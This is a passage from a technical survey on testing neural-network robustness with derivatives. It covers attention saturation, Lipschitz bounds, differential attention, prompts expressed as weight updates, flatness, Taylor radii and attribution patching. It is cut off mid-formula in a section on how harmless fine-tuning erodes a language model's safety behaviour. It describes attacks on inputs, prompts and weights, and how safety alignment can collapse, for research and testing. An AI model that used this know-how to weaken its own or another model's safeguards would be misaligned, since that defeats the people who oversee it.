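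Saturation protects the head, but much less than the slopes suggest. The slope at a gap of 1 is about 4,300 times the slope at a gap of 10. Yet to bring the gap down to −2, an attacker has to move M by 2.1 units when the gap starts at 1 and by 8.5 units when it starts at 10, only four times as far. The tester can avoid this error by differentiating the gap and then working out how far it has to fall before the output is wrong. The gap changes at the same rate of 1.41 in both cases. The previous section gave the same reason for preferring logit differences to probabilities.

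Whether an attacker can change a gap by 12 depends on the threat model. Someone who edits a prompt replaces whole tokens, which can change the scores by large amounts. Someone who edits the weights needs a smaller change when the token vectors are longer. If both vectors were 10 times as long and M were 100 times smaller, the scores would be the same, but a change of 0.085 in M would be enough to change the gap by 12.

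Duvvuri and Dhillon derive the same two-token slope, but treat saturation as a training problem, because flat slopes slow learning in the query and key weights. Yudin and colleagues show that the upper bounds on the slopes with respect to W_Q and W_K contain the norm of S as a factor, so these slopes vanish when every token's attention is fully concentrated. But the slope with respect to W_V does not pass through softmax, so it need not vanish. A tester who perturbs only the query and key weights of a saturated head would miss an attack on its value weights.

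### Bounds on a whole head

A change in the input also changes the queries, keys and values. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant with respect to its input if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their proof uses a token whose vector is zero. All its scores are zero, so its attention is uniform and its output is the average of the inputs. As the token moves away from zero, its attention shifts towards some of the other tokens, and the further apart the other tokens are, the faster the output changes.

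If each token is a single number, with M = 1 and W_V = 1, and the tokens are 0, R and −R, then the slope of the first token's output with respect to its own input is 2R²/3 + 1/3. This slope is 67 at R = 10 and about 6,667 at R = 100, and it grows without limit as R increases. The norm of S for this token is 1/3 for every R, so a low norm of S doesn't guarantee a stable output.

Limiting the size of the inputs makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but its value depends on the limit. In *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), Castin, Ablin and Peyré show that for token vectors of bounded length, the constant grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens, and they construct inputs for which it grows that fast.

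Yudin and colleagues add the attention pattern to the calculation. Let X be the table of token vectors, P the attention pattern, and ‖·‖ the norm of a matrix. They prove that the norm of the head's Jacobian with respect to its input is at most

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² · ‖M‖ · max‖S‖).

The factor ‖W_V‖ accounts for the step from tokens to values. Inside the brackets, ‖P‖ is the effect of changing the values while the pattern stays fixed. It can be as large as √N, when every token attends to the same one. The remaining term is the effect of changing the pattern. It includes a factor of 2 because each token affects the scores as both a query and a key. One factor of ‖X‖ comes from the scores and the other from the values that the new pattern mixes. ‖M‖ sets how strongly the scores respond. The last factor is the largest softmax norm for any token in the input.

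For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the bound is about 134, while the true norm is about 67. The factor ‖X‖² grows with R, so the bound is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that no single constant covers all inputs. In a large vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images), Yudin and colleagues found that their bound was tighter, on average over 5,000 images, than two earlier bounds, including that of Castin and colleagues.

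The formula limits the slope at one input, although the paper calls it a local Lipschitz bound. To limit how much the output can change within some distance, we need the formula's largest value over all inputs within that distance. In a saturated head, max‖S‖ can be almost zero at the measured input and close to 1/2 at a nearby one.

Other researchers have changed the attention mechanism so that a finite constant holds for all inputs. Kim and colleagues replace the product of query and key with the negative squared distance between them, and use the same weights to compute both. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) presents a design in which, for any fixed context, the output never moves further than the query token does. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in guarantees, no transformer is yet known to be certified against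 input changes as large as those certified for convolutional networks, an older type of image model.

### Training for a lower bound

Yudin and colleagues also used their result in a training regulariser, JaSMin, which adds a penalty to the loss based on the softmax norm of the worst token in each head. One version penalises the norm itself, which pushes attention towards either extreme, uniform or concentrated. Another penalises a ratio and favours spreading attention evenly over at least k tokens.

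They fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and attacked it by changing each pixel by up to 2/255 or 4/255 of the full brightness range. They used two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient of the loss in several small steps, while AutoAttack combines four attacks and is usually harder to resist. The table gives the percentage of images the model classified correctly.

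| Training | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.05 | 27.47 | 13.11 | 2.10 |
| JaSMin, norm penalty | 88.83 | 32.58 | 18.90 | 3.62 |
| JaSMin, ratio penalty (k = 10) | 91.08 | 30.29 | 15.47 | 2.45 |

JaSMin considerably lowered the norm of the full model's Jacobian, but AutoAttack still defeated the model on more than 96% of the images. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the best accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 6.86% to 11.95%. Accuracy without an attack fell from 98.00% to 96.37%, and accuracy under a simpler one-step attack also fell. The norm penalty favors saturation, so part of its gain against PGD may come from flatter gradients that are harder to follow. These accuracy figures can't distinguish this effect from a real improvement. The ratio penalty can't be applied directly to language models with masks,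 because the first few tokens have fewer than k tokens to attend to.

Some evidence suggests that models with concentrated attention can be robust for a reason other than softmax saturation. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. Earlier work links these values to attention sinks, tokens that absorb nearly all the attention. Setting the four largest values to zero in a small language model reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 59.4% to 2.0%, while zeroing four random values reduced it only to 57.3%. The paper proposes that the large values keep the model's internal state far from the kinks in its non-linear functions. However, zeroing the largest values also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%,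 so some of the lost stability may reflect general damage to the model.

### Differential attention

Differential attention is a newer design that computes two attention patterns, P_1 and P_2, and uses P_1 − λP_2 in place of a single pattern. The weight λ usually starts at 0.8 and changes during training. The subtraction is meant to cancel attention that both patterns give to irrelevant tokens. However, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* that it can also make attention more sensitive to the input, and so less robust.

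Their argument concerns the gradients g_1 and g_2 of the two patterns with respect to a change in the input. If θ is the angle between them, the squared length of the combined gradient is

‖g_1‖² + λ²‖g_2‖² − 2λ‖g_1‖‖g_2‖ cos θ.

Suppose both gradients have length one and λ is 0.8. The combined gradient has length 0.2 if they point the same way and 1.8 if they point in opposite directions, which Takahashi and colleagues call negative gradient alignment. If they are at right angles, it has length 1.28, so differential attention would be more sensitive than standard attention if the latter also had a gradient of length one.

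Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages the gradients of the two attention patterns to point in opposing directions, because the subtraction sharpens the result most when P_1 rises where P_2 falls. But cancelling noise that both patterns share requires gradients that point the same way, and the argument doesn't show which effect is stronger. Their measurements are better evidence. In single-layer models trained on CIFAR images, the gradients pointed in opposing directions (a negative cosine) most of the time. In DiffCLIP, a differential version of the image-and-text model CLIP, opposing gradients were most common in the first layer.

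The experiments compared vision transformers with and without differential attention on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and compared CLIP with DiffCLIP on COCO and ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's prediction. Single-layer models with differential attention were easier to attack than those without it in every CIFAR comparison. DiffCLIP was consistently easier to attack than CLIP on COCO, but the differences on ImageNet were small.

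On CIFAR-10, attacks that changed each pixel by up to 1/255 succeeded against the single-layer differential model 41% of the time with an initial λ of 0.5, 85% at 0.8 and 42% at 0.95. The formula explains the rise if the gradients oppose each other, but it explains the fall only if the gradients also changed. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that too much subtraction weakens the effect.

Differential attention helped in some deeper models. At 1/255 on the CIFAR images, attacks succeeded less often as the number of layers grew, and the deeper differential models became harder to attack than standard ones. At 4/255 the advantage disappeared, and attacks on both kinds of model usually succeeded. The results differed on Tiny ImageNet, where attacks on the four-layer differential model succeeded more often than attacks on the standard one at 1/255 (28.2% against 23.1%) and slightly less often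 at 4/255 (63.2% against 64.9%).

The paper attributes the effect to each layer cancelling some of the disturbance left by the one before. Its formula doesn't predict at what depth the advantage should appear, because it raises the sensitivity of both designs to the same power, so whichever is lower at one layer stays lower at every depth. The evidence for the effect is therefore experimental. In the experiments, the average sensitivity of the individual layers, estimated from random changes to the input, rose with depth. A tester relying on that average would have expected the deeper differential models to be the easiest to attack at 1/255, but they were the hardest.

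## What do derivatives with respect to weights say about manipulated inputs?

The attacks on vision transformers in the previous section changed pixels, not the weights. Many attackers can change only the input, so a tester who measures directional derivatives in weight space needs a way to convert them into statements about inputs. An exact conversion exists for a network's first layer, but only for one input at a time.

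### An input change as a weight change

Suppose the first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W, and an attacker adds d to the input. The layer then computes Wx + Wd instead of Wx. A change D to the weights has the same effect on this input if Dx = Wd. One such matrix is

D = W·d·x′ / |x|²,

where x′ is x written as a row and |x| is its length. Because x′x = |x|², multiplying D by x gives Wd, so

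W(x + d) = (W + D)x.

The rest of the network receives the same numbers either way, so it gives the same output. D is a rank-one matrix, a column times a row. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is |Wd|/|x|, and no smaller change to W has the same effect on Wx.

For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, x = (3, 4) and d = (0.5, 0). Then |x| is 5, the first row of D is 0.5 · (3, 4)/25 = (0.06, 0.08), and the second row is zero. The changed weights add 0.06 · 3 + 0.08 · 4 = 0.5 to the first output, the same amount the attacker's change to the input adds. The weight change has size 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the input change, because each weight change is multiplied by an entry of x.

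On an image with every pixel at half brightness, an attack that changes each pixel by 8/255 moves the input by about 6% of its length. The norm of the matching D is therefore at most about 6% of the norm of W.

The two slopes also match. Moving the input along d and moving the weights along D change the output at the same rate, so an input slope is one particular directional derivative in weight space. This gives a limit on the steepest input slope:

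steepest input slope ≤ ‖W‖ · (steepest slope along W) / |x|.

In the two-weight network from the first section, with x = 1 and weights (1, 2), the slope along the first weight is 2 and the limit is 1 · 2/1 = 2, which equals the true input slope. For the equivalent weights (10, 0.2), the slope along the first weight falls to 0.2, but the limit is still 10 · 0.2/1 = 2. Rescaling shrinks one factor and enlarges the other, so their product avoids the reparameterisation problem that affects the weight slope on its own.

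The limit applies in only one direction. A network can have a steep weight slope and zero input slope, because weight changes can produce outputs that no input change can.

### Where the match breaks down

**Each input needs its own weight change.** On another input y, the matrix D adds Wd · (x·y)/|x|² to the layer's output. In the example, it adds nothing for y = (4, −3), which is at right angles to x, and adds (1, 0) for y = (6, 8), twice the intended amount. One matrix can match separate attacks on several inputs if none of those inputs is a weighted sum of the others. But its rank can be as high as the number of inputs, and its entries may have to be very large if the inputs are nearly parallel. If an attacker adds the same d to every input, though, adding Wd to the layer's biases reproduces the attack on all of them.

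**Many weight changes have no matching input change.** To reproduce the effect of a weight change E on the output for input x, an attacker needs an input change d for which Wd = Ex. Such a d exists only if Ex lies in the range of W, the set of vectors W can produce. If W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), changing the input never affects the second output, but editing the second row can. A layer with more units than inputs always has some output changes that no input change can produce. Even when a suitable d exists, it may be larger than the threat model allows or may not correspond to a real image or word.

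In the two-weight network, attacking the weights was more effective than attacking the input only because the attacker also changed the second weight, which comes after the first layer.

**The network may use the input more than once.** A skip connection adds a layer's input directly to its output. If a layer computes x + Wx, with W and d as in the example, the attacker raises the first output by 1, while D raises it by 0.5. To match the attack, the tester has to shift every use of the input together. In a transformer, a token's vector enters the query, key and value matrices as well as the skip connection. All tokens share those matrices, so a weight change that matches an attack on one token usually affects the other tokens too.

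**A large failure on one input may barely change the average loss.** If a weight change raises the loss by 5 on one input in 10,000 and doesn't change it on the others, the average rises by 0.0005.

### From a slope to a radius

Suppose a tester proves that a network's prediction on x survives every change to W of size up to ρ. The prediction then also survives every input change d for which |Wd| ≤ ρ|x|, which includes every d of length up to

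ρ|x| / ‖W‖.

With ρ = 0.1 in the example, this covers every input change of length up to 0.5. The proof only has to consider weight changes of the form u·x′, where u is any column of the right length. To establish structural immunity, the tester would need such a bound for every input in the stated set, and each input has its own family of weight changes.

A derivative along a single direction D in weight space gives only the rate of change at the start of one path, for one input. It does not give a distance over which the prediction is safe.

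*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) gives the stronger kind of guarantee, which covers simultaneous changes to the input and the weights. For each training input, it takes the network's margin, subtracts the most margin that the permitted input change could remove, and divides the remainder by twice a local Lipschitz constant for the weights. The smallest result over the training set is the radius within which the weights can change. Allowing larger input changes therefore leaves less room for weight changes. The guarantee covers only the training inputs, so it does not show that the network is safe on new ones.

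### Prompts as weight updates

The same algebra applies inside a language model. A transformer block is an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Only attention brings in information from other tokens, so a prompt affects the MLP just by changing its input. A change to the MLP's first weight matrix can reproduce that effect.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, work this out for the last token of a prompt. Write A(x) for the attention layer's output when that token is alone, and A(C, x) for its output when the context C comes before it. If ΔA is the difference, A(C, x) − A(x), then removing the context and adding

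ΔW = (W·ΔA)·A(x)′ / |A(x)|²

to the MLP's first weight matrix W leaves the block's output unchanged. This is the earlier formula for D, with A(x) in place of the input and ΔA in place of the attack.

For the attention head in the previous section, suppose the last token has the value 1, the single context token has the value 3, and the context token's score is higher by 1. Without the context, the last token attends only to itself, so A(x) = 1. With the context, the output is 2.46. The update is therefore 1.46 · W, so adding the context has the same effect as multiplying W by 2.46.

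The theorem also applies to part of a context. If an attacker inserts text before the last token, the tester can treat the rest of the prompt as the starting point and calculate the weight update that corresponds to the inserted text alone. Blocks with a skip connection also need a change of ΔA in the MLP's final bias.

Dherin and colleagues tested the formula on a one-block transformer trained to do linear regression from worked examples in its prompt. They calculated the loss with the examples present, then removed the examples, updated the weights using the formula and recalculated the loss. The two losses were almost identical at every stage of training. Since the formula is an algebraic identity, this result mainly confirms that the calculation works in practice.

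Their further claim, that reading a prompt resembles gradient descent, needs more evidence. They write the updates from successive tokens as gradient steps, but they construct the loss for each step from the update itself, and one could describe any sequence of updates that way. Their comparison with real fine-tuning is more informative. Over 100 trials, they either added examples to the model's prompt or fine-tuned the MLP's weight matrix on the same examples, one at a time, and the test loss fell similarly, though not identically, under both methods.

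The original theorem covers one block, the last token and the first token that the model generates. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extend it to every token position and every block. They also include layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before the attention layer and again before the MLP. If f is the MLP's full input without the context and g is its full input at position i with the context, the update is

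ΔW = W·(g − f)·f′ / |f|²,

together with a change to the final bias. The formula matched the actual outputs of a five-block transformer on regression tasks.

Applying these updates for the last token in every block produces an edited model that makes the same next-token prediction without the prompt. A tester could therefore calculate the update for a suspicious prompt and take a derivative along it. But Innocenti and Achour point out that different positions have different updates, so this direction applies only to one token's computation. In the one-head example, changing the last token's value from 1 to 2 while keeping the score gap reduces the update from 1.46 · W to 0.37 · W. Each new word the model writes becomes the last token and needs its own update.

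The weight edit that imitates a prompt changes from token to token, so a prompt is not equivalent to a single edit of the stored weights that applies to every token, such as adding a direction that Fierro and Roger obtain by weight arithmetic.

Prompts also reach only a small part of weight space. In the first block, every update for a given last token has the same row, A(x)′, and its column must lie in the range of W. Suppose the model uses 4,096 numbers per token and its MLP has 16,384 units in the first layer. W then has about 67 million entries, but the updates that prompts can produce for that token span at most 4,096 dimensions. A random direction of length one typically has a component of length only 1/128 in that space. We can therefore infer little about a model's response to prompts from its response to random weight changes. Directions built from real or adversarial prompts would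 make a better test, including the altered worked examples that Anwar and colleagues used against in-context regression.

### Flatness and adversarial training

Given this conversion, a network whose loss stays low when its weights change might also resist attacks on its inputs. Researchers have mostly studied this idea in networks that already have some resistance from adversarial training. Each step of this training attacks the current batch of images, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly.

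Adversarial training often works much better on the training images than on new ones. In one image classifier, accuracy under attack was 84% on the training set but 43% on the test set. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, found that this gap tended to be smaller when the loss on attacked images was flatter in weight space. They measured flatness by moving the weights in random directions and attacking the images again after each move. Earlier studies, which had not found the expected link, reused the attacks made for the original weights and so underestimated the loss.

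They then developed a training method that attacks the weights as well as the images. Each step has three parts:

1. Change every image in the batch to raise the loss, within the usual limit per pixel.
2. Move the weights in the direction that raises the average loss on these images fastest. The size of the move in each layer is a small fraction of that layer's size, often 0.5%.
3. Calculate the gradient at the moved weights, and use it to update the original ones.

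This added about 8% to the training time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it raised the best accuracy under attack from 52.79% to 55.39%. With a larger network and five versions of adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points. Gradient masking is less likely to explain an improvement against AutoAttack, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks does not use gradients.

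The effect of a weight change depended heavily on its direction. A worst-case change of 0.5% raised the loss on attacked images considerably, while random changes had an obvious effect only when they were as large as the weights. Training with small random changes barely improved robustness, and training with large ones reduced it.

Wu and colleagues compared several versions of adversarial training and found that stopping early gave the flattest loss but not the highest accuracy under attack. Training had stopped when the network could resist attacks on only about 60% of its training images. Increasing the weight changes in their own method to 2% also gave the flattest loss of the settings they tried, but reduced robustness on both training and test images. A network can have a small gap between training and test performance because it does poorly on both.

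Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, replaced visual comparisons of flatness with two numerical measures. The average-case measure is the mean rise in the loss on attacked images when the weights move in random directions, by up to 50% of each layer's size. The worst-case measure uses the most harmful weight change that a search finds within a limit of 0.075%. Both are computed by attacking the images again after the weights move. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. Robust error is the percentage of test images that the network got wrong under AutoAttack, and lower values are better in every column.

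| Version of adversarial training | Robust error | Average-case rise in loss | Worst-case rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| With AutoAugment (automatic image alterations) | 54.0 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| With worst-case weight changes | 54.3 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat regions) | 58.6 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Standard | 62.8 | 1.21 | 6.48 |

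Entropy-SGD gave the flattest network on average over random weight directions and AutoAugment the flattest in the worst-case direction, but the network trained with extra images was the most robust. Across all the models, flatness correlated strongly with the loss on attacked images for the average-case measure (0.85) and less strongly for the worst-case one (0.54). Stutz and colleagues note that the worst-case measure depends more on the chosen distance, which makes models harder to compare. The largest curvature of the loss did not correlate with robustness. Rescaling the weights of one network changed this curvature from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

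These results offer only limited support for a directional-derivative test. Both studies measured the loss on attacked images, so their flatness measures already included the input attacks. Stutz and colleagues say that one cannot expect flatness of the loss on unaltered images to track robustness. The weight changes were also finite, and very large in the average-case measure, so a derivative at the trained weights might rank the same networks differently.

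### From flatness to a guarantee

A later line of work starts from the ordinary loss and tries to derive a guarantee. It splits a network into a feature extractor, which turns an input into a vector of features φ, and a last weight matrix w, which turns the features into logits. In *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021) use the identity

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ,

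where A is any square matrix. Choosing A = d·φ′/|φ|² gives the rank-one change from the start of this section, now applied to the features.

Petzka and colleagues wanted to explain why flat networks often do well on new data, and their argument does not show that these networks resist attack. They use the same A for every example, average the effect over the dataset, and assume that the training data are representative and that the right answer stays the same in a small region around each example's features. Their measure, relative flatness, combines the curvature of the loss with the size of the weights in one layer. A simpler version, called relative sharpness, multiplies the squared norm of w by the trace of the Hessian, and a high value means that the loss is less flat.

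Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use relative sharpness to limit the damage from an attack on the input. If the attacker moves the input by at most δ, the loss on that input rises by at most

δ²L²κ / (2r²) + δ³kmL⁶ / (24r³).

Here κ is the relative sharpness at that input, L is a Lipschitz constant for the feature extractor, r is a lower bound on the length of the feature vector, k is the number of classes and m is the number of features. The first term comes from the curvature of the loss. The second accounts for changes in that curvature as the features move.

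A flatter loss shrinks only the first term. Suppose κ is zero, k = 10, m = 512, and L and r are both 1. Under the bound, the loss then rises by less than 0.1 for input changes of up to about 0.078. If L is 10 instead, that distance falls to about 0.00078. Even perfect flatness in the last layer gives little protection if the feature extractor can turn a small input change into a large feature change. Walter and colleagues say they did not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

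The bound also assumes that the slope of the loss is zero for the input being tested. At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes for individual inputs may be nonzero and cancel out. The tester would then have to add a term for the input's slope. This term is proportional to δ, so it matters most for small attacks.

### Flat regions with wrong answers

Relative sharpness has a simple formula for a network that ends in softmax and uses the standard training loss. If p_j is the probability of class j, then for a single input

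κ = |w|² · |φ|² · [p_1(1 − p_1) + … + p_k(1 − p_k)].

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. With two classes and a logit difference of 10, the factor in brackets is about 0.00009 whichever answer the network favours, although the loss is almost zero if that answer is right and about 10 if it is wrong. The factor is largest, at 0.5, when the two answers are equally likely. For the same weights and length of feature vector, the loss is therefore flat wherever the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong.

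Walter and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 after training. Larger factors made the loss flatter around most images, and a weak attack then raised the loss less. With the largest factors, the loss stayed almost constant for much of the attack and then rose suddenly. Apart from any bias in the last layer, this scaling multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so the scaled networks give the same labels as the original on every image, attacked or not. A company could therefore use scaling to make its network look much flatter without preventing any misclassifications.

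An attack can also end in a flat region. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) tracks relative sharpness over ten steps of PGD on four kinds of image classifier. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps as the images approached the boundary between two answers. It then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising and the answers stayed wrong. A tester who measured flatness only at the end of the attack could mistake these images for safe ones.

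Adversarial training moved the flat regions further from the original images. In networks trained against stronger attacks, sharpness peaked later in the attack, and for some of these networks the image was still in a sharp region when the attack ended. A stronger attack with more steps could still find flat regions where adversarially trained networks gave wrong answers.

The pattern was weaker in three language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. Attacks on their prompts rarely reached a truly flat region, which the 2024 paper attributes to the weakness of the attacks and the difficulty of searching through discrete words. The theory is also less complete for these models. In an image classifier built from ReLU and linear layers, all the curvature of the loss starts at the output, so the 2025 paper can focus on the last layer. Attention adds its own curvature, so a transformer can have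 sharp directions in earlier layers even when its last layer is flat.

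## How far from the measured point does a derivative hold?

A derivative describes a function at one point, but an attacker moves away from it. A saturated attention head, for example, looks insensitive until the gap between its scores closes. Taylor's theorem shows how the error of a linear estimate grows with distance and what a tester must know to bound that error.

### The Taylor expansion along a direction

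Fix an input and a direction v of length one, and let f(s) be the network's output after the weights move a distance s along v. If f is smooth enough, then

f(s) = f(0) + as + bs²/2 + cs³/6 + R(s),

where a, b and c are the first, second and third derivatives of f at the starting point. The linear term, as, is the change that the directional derivative predicts. The quadratic term corrects for the slope changing as the weights move, and it has the same sign whether they move forwards or backwards. The cubic term corrects for changes in the curvature.

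The remainder R(s) has size at most Ms⁴/24, where M is the largest absolute value of the fourth derivative between the starting point and s. Halving the distance halves the linear term but divides the quadratic term by four and the cubic term by eight, so the linear term dominates close enough to the start, unless a is zero.

In the two-weight network at weights (1, 2), the directional derivative along (1, −2)/√5 is zero, and the output after moving a distance s is 2 − 2s²/5. The output falls to the failure threshold of 1 at s = 1.58 and reaches 0 at s = √5. An attacker can therefore make the network fail by moving in a direction where the derivative is zero, although the steepest direction reaches the threshold in about a third of the distance.

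### A radius for the linear estimate

A tester can use b and c to estimate how far the linear prediction is reliable. Choose a fraction r, such as 0.5, and find the distance at which the quadratic and cubic terms could together reach r times the linear term:

|b|s²/2 + |c|s³/6 = r|a|s.

Dividing by s gives |c|s²/6 + |b|s/2 = r|a|, a quadratic equation whose positive solution is

s = 12r|a| / (3|b| + √(9b² + 24r|a||c|)).

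The absolute values make this radius conservative, because the quadratic and cubic terms may partly cancel. Along (1, −2)/√5 the radius is zero, which is correct because the linear estimate is useless there. The radius measures how reliable the estimate is, not how robust the network is, since a steeper slope lengthens the radius but also makes the direction better to attack.

The formula leaves out R(s), so it limits the linear estimate's error relative to the cubic approximation, not relative to the network itself. Along the steepest direction, (2, 1)/√5, the two-weight network's output is 2 + √5·s + 2s²/5, and with r = 0.5 the radius is 2.80. If the weights move backwards, w1 reaches zero at a distance of 1.12. The ReLU then holds the output at 0, and no derivative at the starting point contains information about this kink. At a distance of 2.80, the linear estimate predicts a drop of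 6.25 and the cubic approximation a drop of 3.13, but the output drops by only 2. The linear estimate is therefore wrong by 68% of its own size, more than the 50% that r = 0.5 allows.

Smooth functions can also exceed the limit, usually by less. For the saturated attention head with a score gap of 10, the formula gives a radius of 0.79, measured as a change in the gap. At that distance the linear estimate is off by 52%, because of the fourth-order and higher terms. The radius is still a useful warning here, since redirecting the head required a change of 12, well outside the radius.

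The radius is guaranteed only if the tester has a bound, such as M, that holds along the whole segment. Derivatives at the starting point cannot provide one.

### Testing the radius on language models

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this radius on eight language models with between 130 million and 3 billion parameters. The experiments steered the models' activations (their internal values), not their weights. Researchers who steer activations commonly add a direction with a multiplier of 1.

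The experiment used 120 inputs per model and seven methods of finding directions, with random directions as a baseline. The predicted radius for each direction and input came from the first three derivatives of the next-token loss. The measured radius was the size of push at which the model's response stopped being roughly proportional to the push. Among the cases that gave a clear measurement, the predicted and measured radii had correlations of 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model. Directions with longer predicted radii therefore tend to stay linear for longer, but the correlation does not show that the linear range always extends as far as predicted, which is what a tester would want to know.

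At a multiplier of 1, the response was usually outside the linear range. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, the linearity test failed on 52% to 100% of inputs, with a median of 92%. On the Gemma model, the slope and the second and third derivatives together predicted the measured radius better than the slope alone. There were too few samples to tell whether this was also true of the Pythia and Mamba models. The results exclude RWKV-7 because its second and third derivatives came out about 1,000 times larger than expected, probably because of how its software computes them.

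The radius was a poor guide to how hard to push. One benchmark requires making a model forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its general capability above a set minimum. The standard method succeeds by pushing along ten directions with a fixed strength. Using the radius to set the strength instead made the model forget less of the dangerous knowledge and lowered its capability below the minimum, at every tolerance tried. The push that worked was 3.1 to 53.7 times the radius, depending on the tolerance. An attacker can likewise succeed far outside the range in which a tester's linear estimate is accurate.

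Radius-based pushes steered a chat model's personality better than the strongest fixed push. One AI judge rated them higher on both effect and coherence for 37 of 45 prompts, but a smaller judge did so for only 21.

The formula also works for a line through weight space, but these numbers don't apply there. An activation push changes particular vectors during one run, while a weight change affects every token and input that passes through those weights, and their sizes are measured in different units. Fierro and Roger's steering directions would be a natural choice for computing the radius in weight space.

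### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, a widely used method for finding which parts of a model produce a behaviour, depends on the same linear estimate. The direct method, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt, reruns the rest of the model and measures how the output score changes. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward run by multiplying the gradient of the score by the change in each activation, δ. This product is the directional derivative along δ, used to predict the effect of a full step of δ.

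In the LessWrong study, attribution patching captured between 23% and 47% of the true effect across three model families, in every combination of model and layer with a clear enough signal. But linear estimates can also be too large, so no single correction factor would fix both kinds of error. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and true effects (an R² of 0.27), and its line of best fit suggested that the estimates were roughly twice the true effects. In the outlier that the paper examined, the response levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value.

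Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for 14 pairs of models and tasks. On the five components with the largest true effects, it ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Adding the quadratic term, ½δ′Hδ, reduced the error in 13 of the 14 pairs, including from 7.4% to 0.6% for one task on Gemma-2-2B. In the remaining pair, a task on Pythia-410M, the error rose from 22% to 47% because the step was too long for a quadratic approximation. Splitting that step into five parts and recalculating the derivatives for each brought the error down to 18%.

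A tester can't judge how far a derivative holds by looking only at the component being changed, because the relevant curvature depends on the whole network downstream of the change. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own non-linear function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%.

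The paper also bounds the error that remains after the quadratic correction. This bound requires a constant that limits how quickly the Hessian changes along the whole path. Zhang and Wang estimated the constant from the Hessian at three points, and the resulting error bound held in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B. It would have held in every case if the constant had been a true limit, so sampling points along a path does not certify the error bound.

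Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the attribution patching errors of many components on a given prompt have the same sign. They measured a sample of components directly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B this cut the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same compute to check the largest estimates. The average error matters less in a robustness test, because an attacker may need only one badly underestimated component. Zhang and Wang describe one attention head in GPT-2 whose effect attribution patching understated by a factor of 4.4. It ranked 27th by the linear estimate but 7th by its true effect.

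### When the path bends

All these tests move the weights or activations along a straight line. Training follows a curved path, so training that starts in a harmless direction can still end at harmful weights. This matters because fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths problems, often makes a language model more willing to answer dangerous requests. It can seem surprising that such training affects the few directions that control safety, because a random direction in a space of billions of dimensions is almost at right angles to any small set of directions.

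Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that curvature steers the weights into those directions anyway. They measure safety by the model's average log-probability for ideal answers, and define the safety loss as how far this average falls after fine-tuning. Their main analysis assumes that the original model gives every ideal answer the right probability. The safety loss then has zero slope in every direction, and for a small weight change Δ it is approximately ½Δ′FΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix for the safety data. An appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that the safety loss is at least ½Δ′FΔ minus a cubic error.

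The argument has three conditions. Low-rank sensitivity means that a few directions account for almost all the curvature in F. Initial orthogonality means that the fine-tuning gradient starts with almost no component in those directions. Curvature coupling means that the gradient turns towards them as training moves the weights.

To see how the conditions combine, write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H for its Hessian. Springer and colleagues treat training as continuous movement with velocity −g. As the weights move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate Hg. After a training time t, the weights have moved by

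−tg + ½t²Hg,

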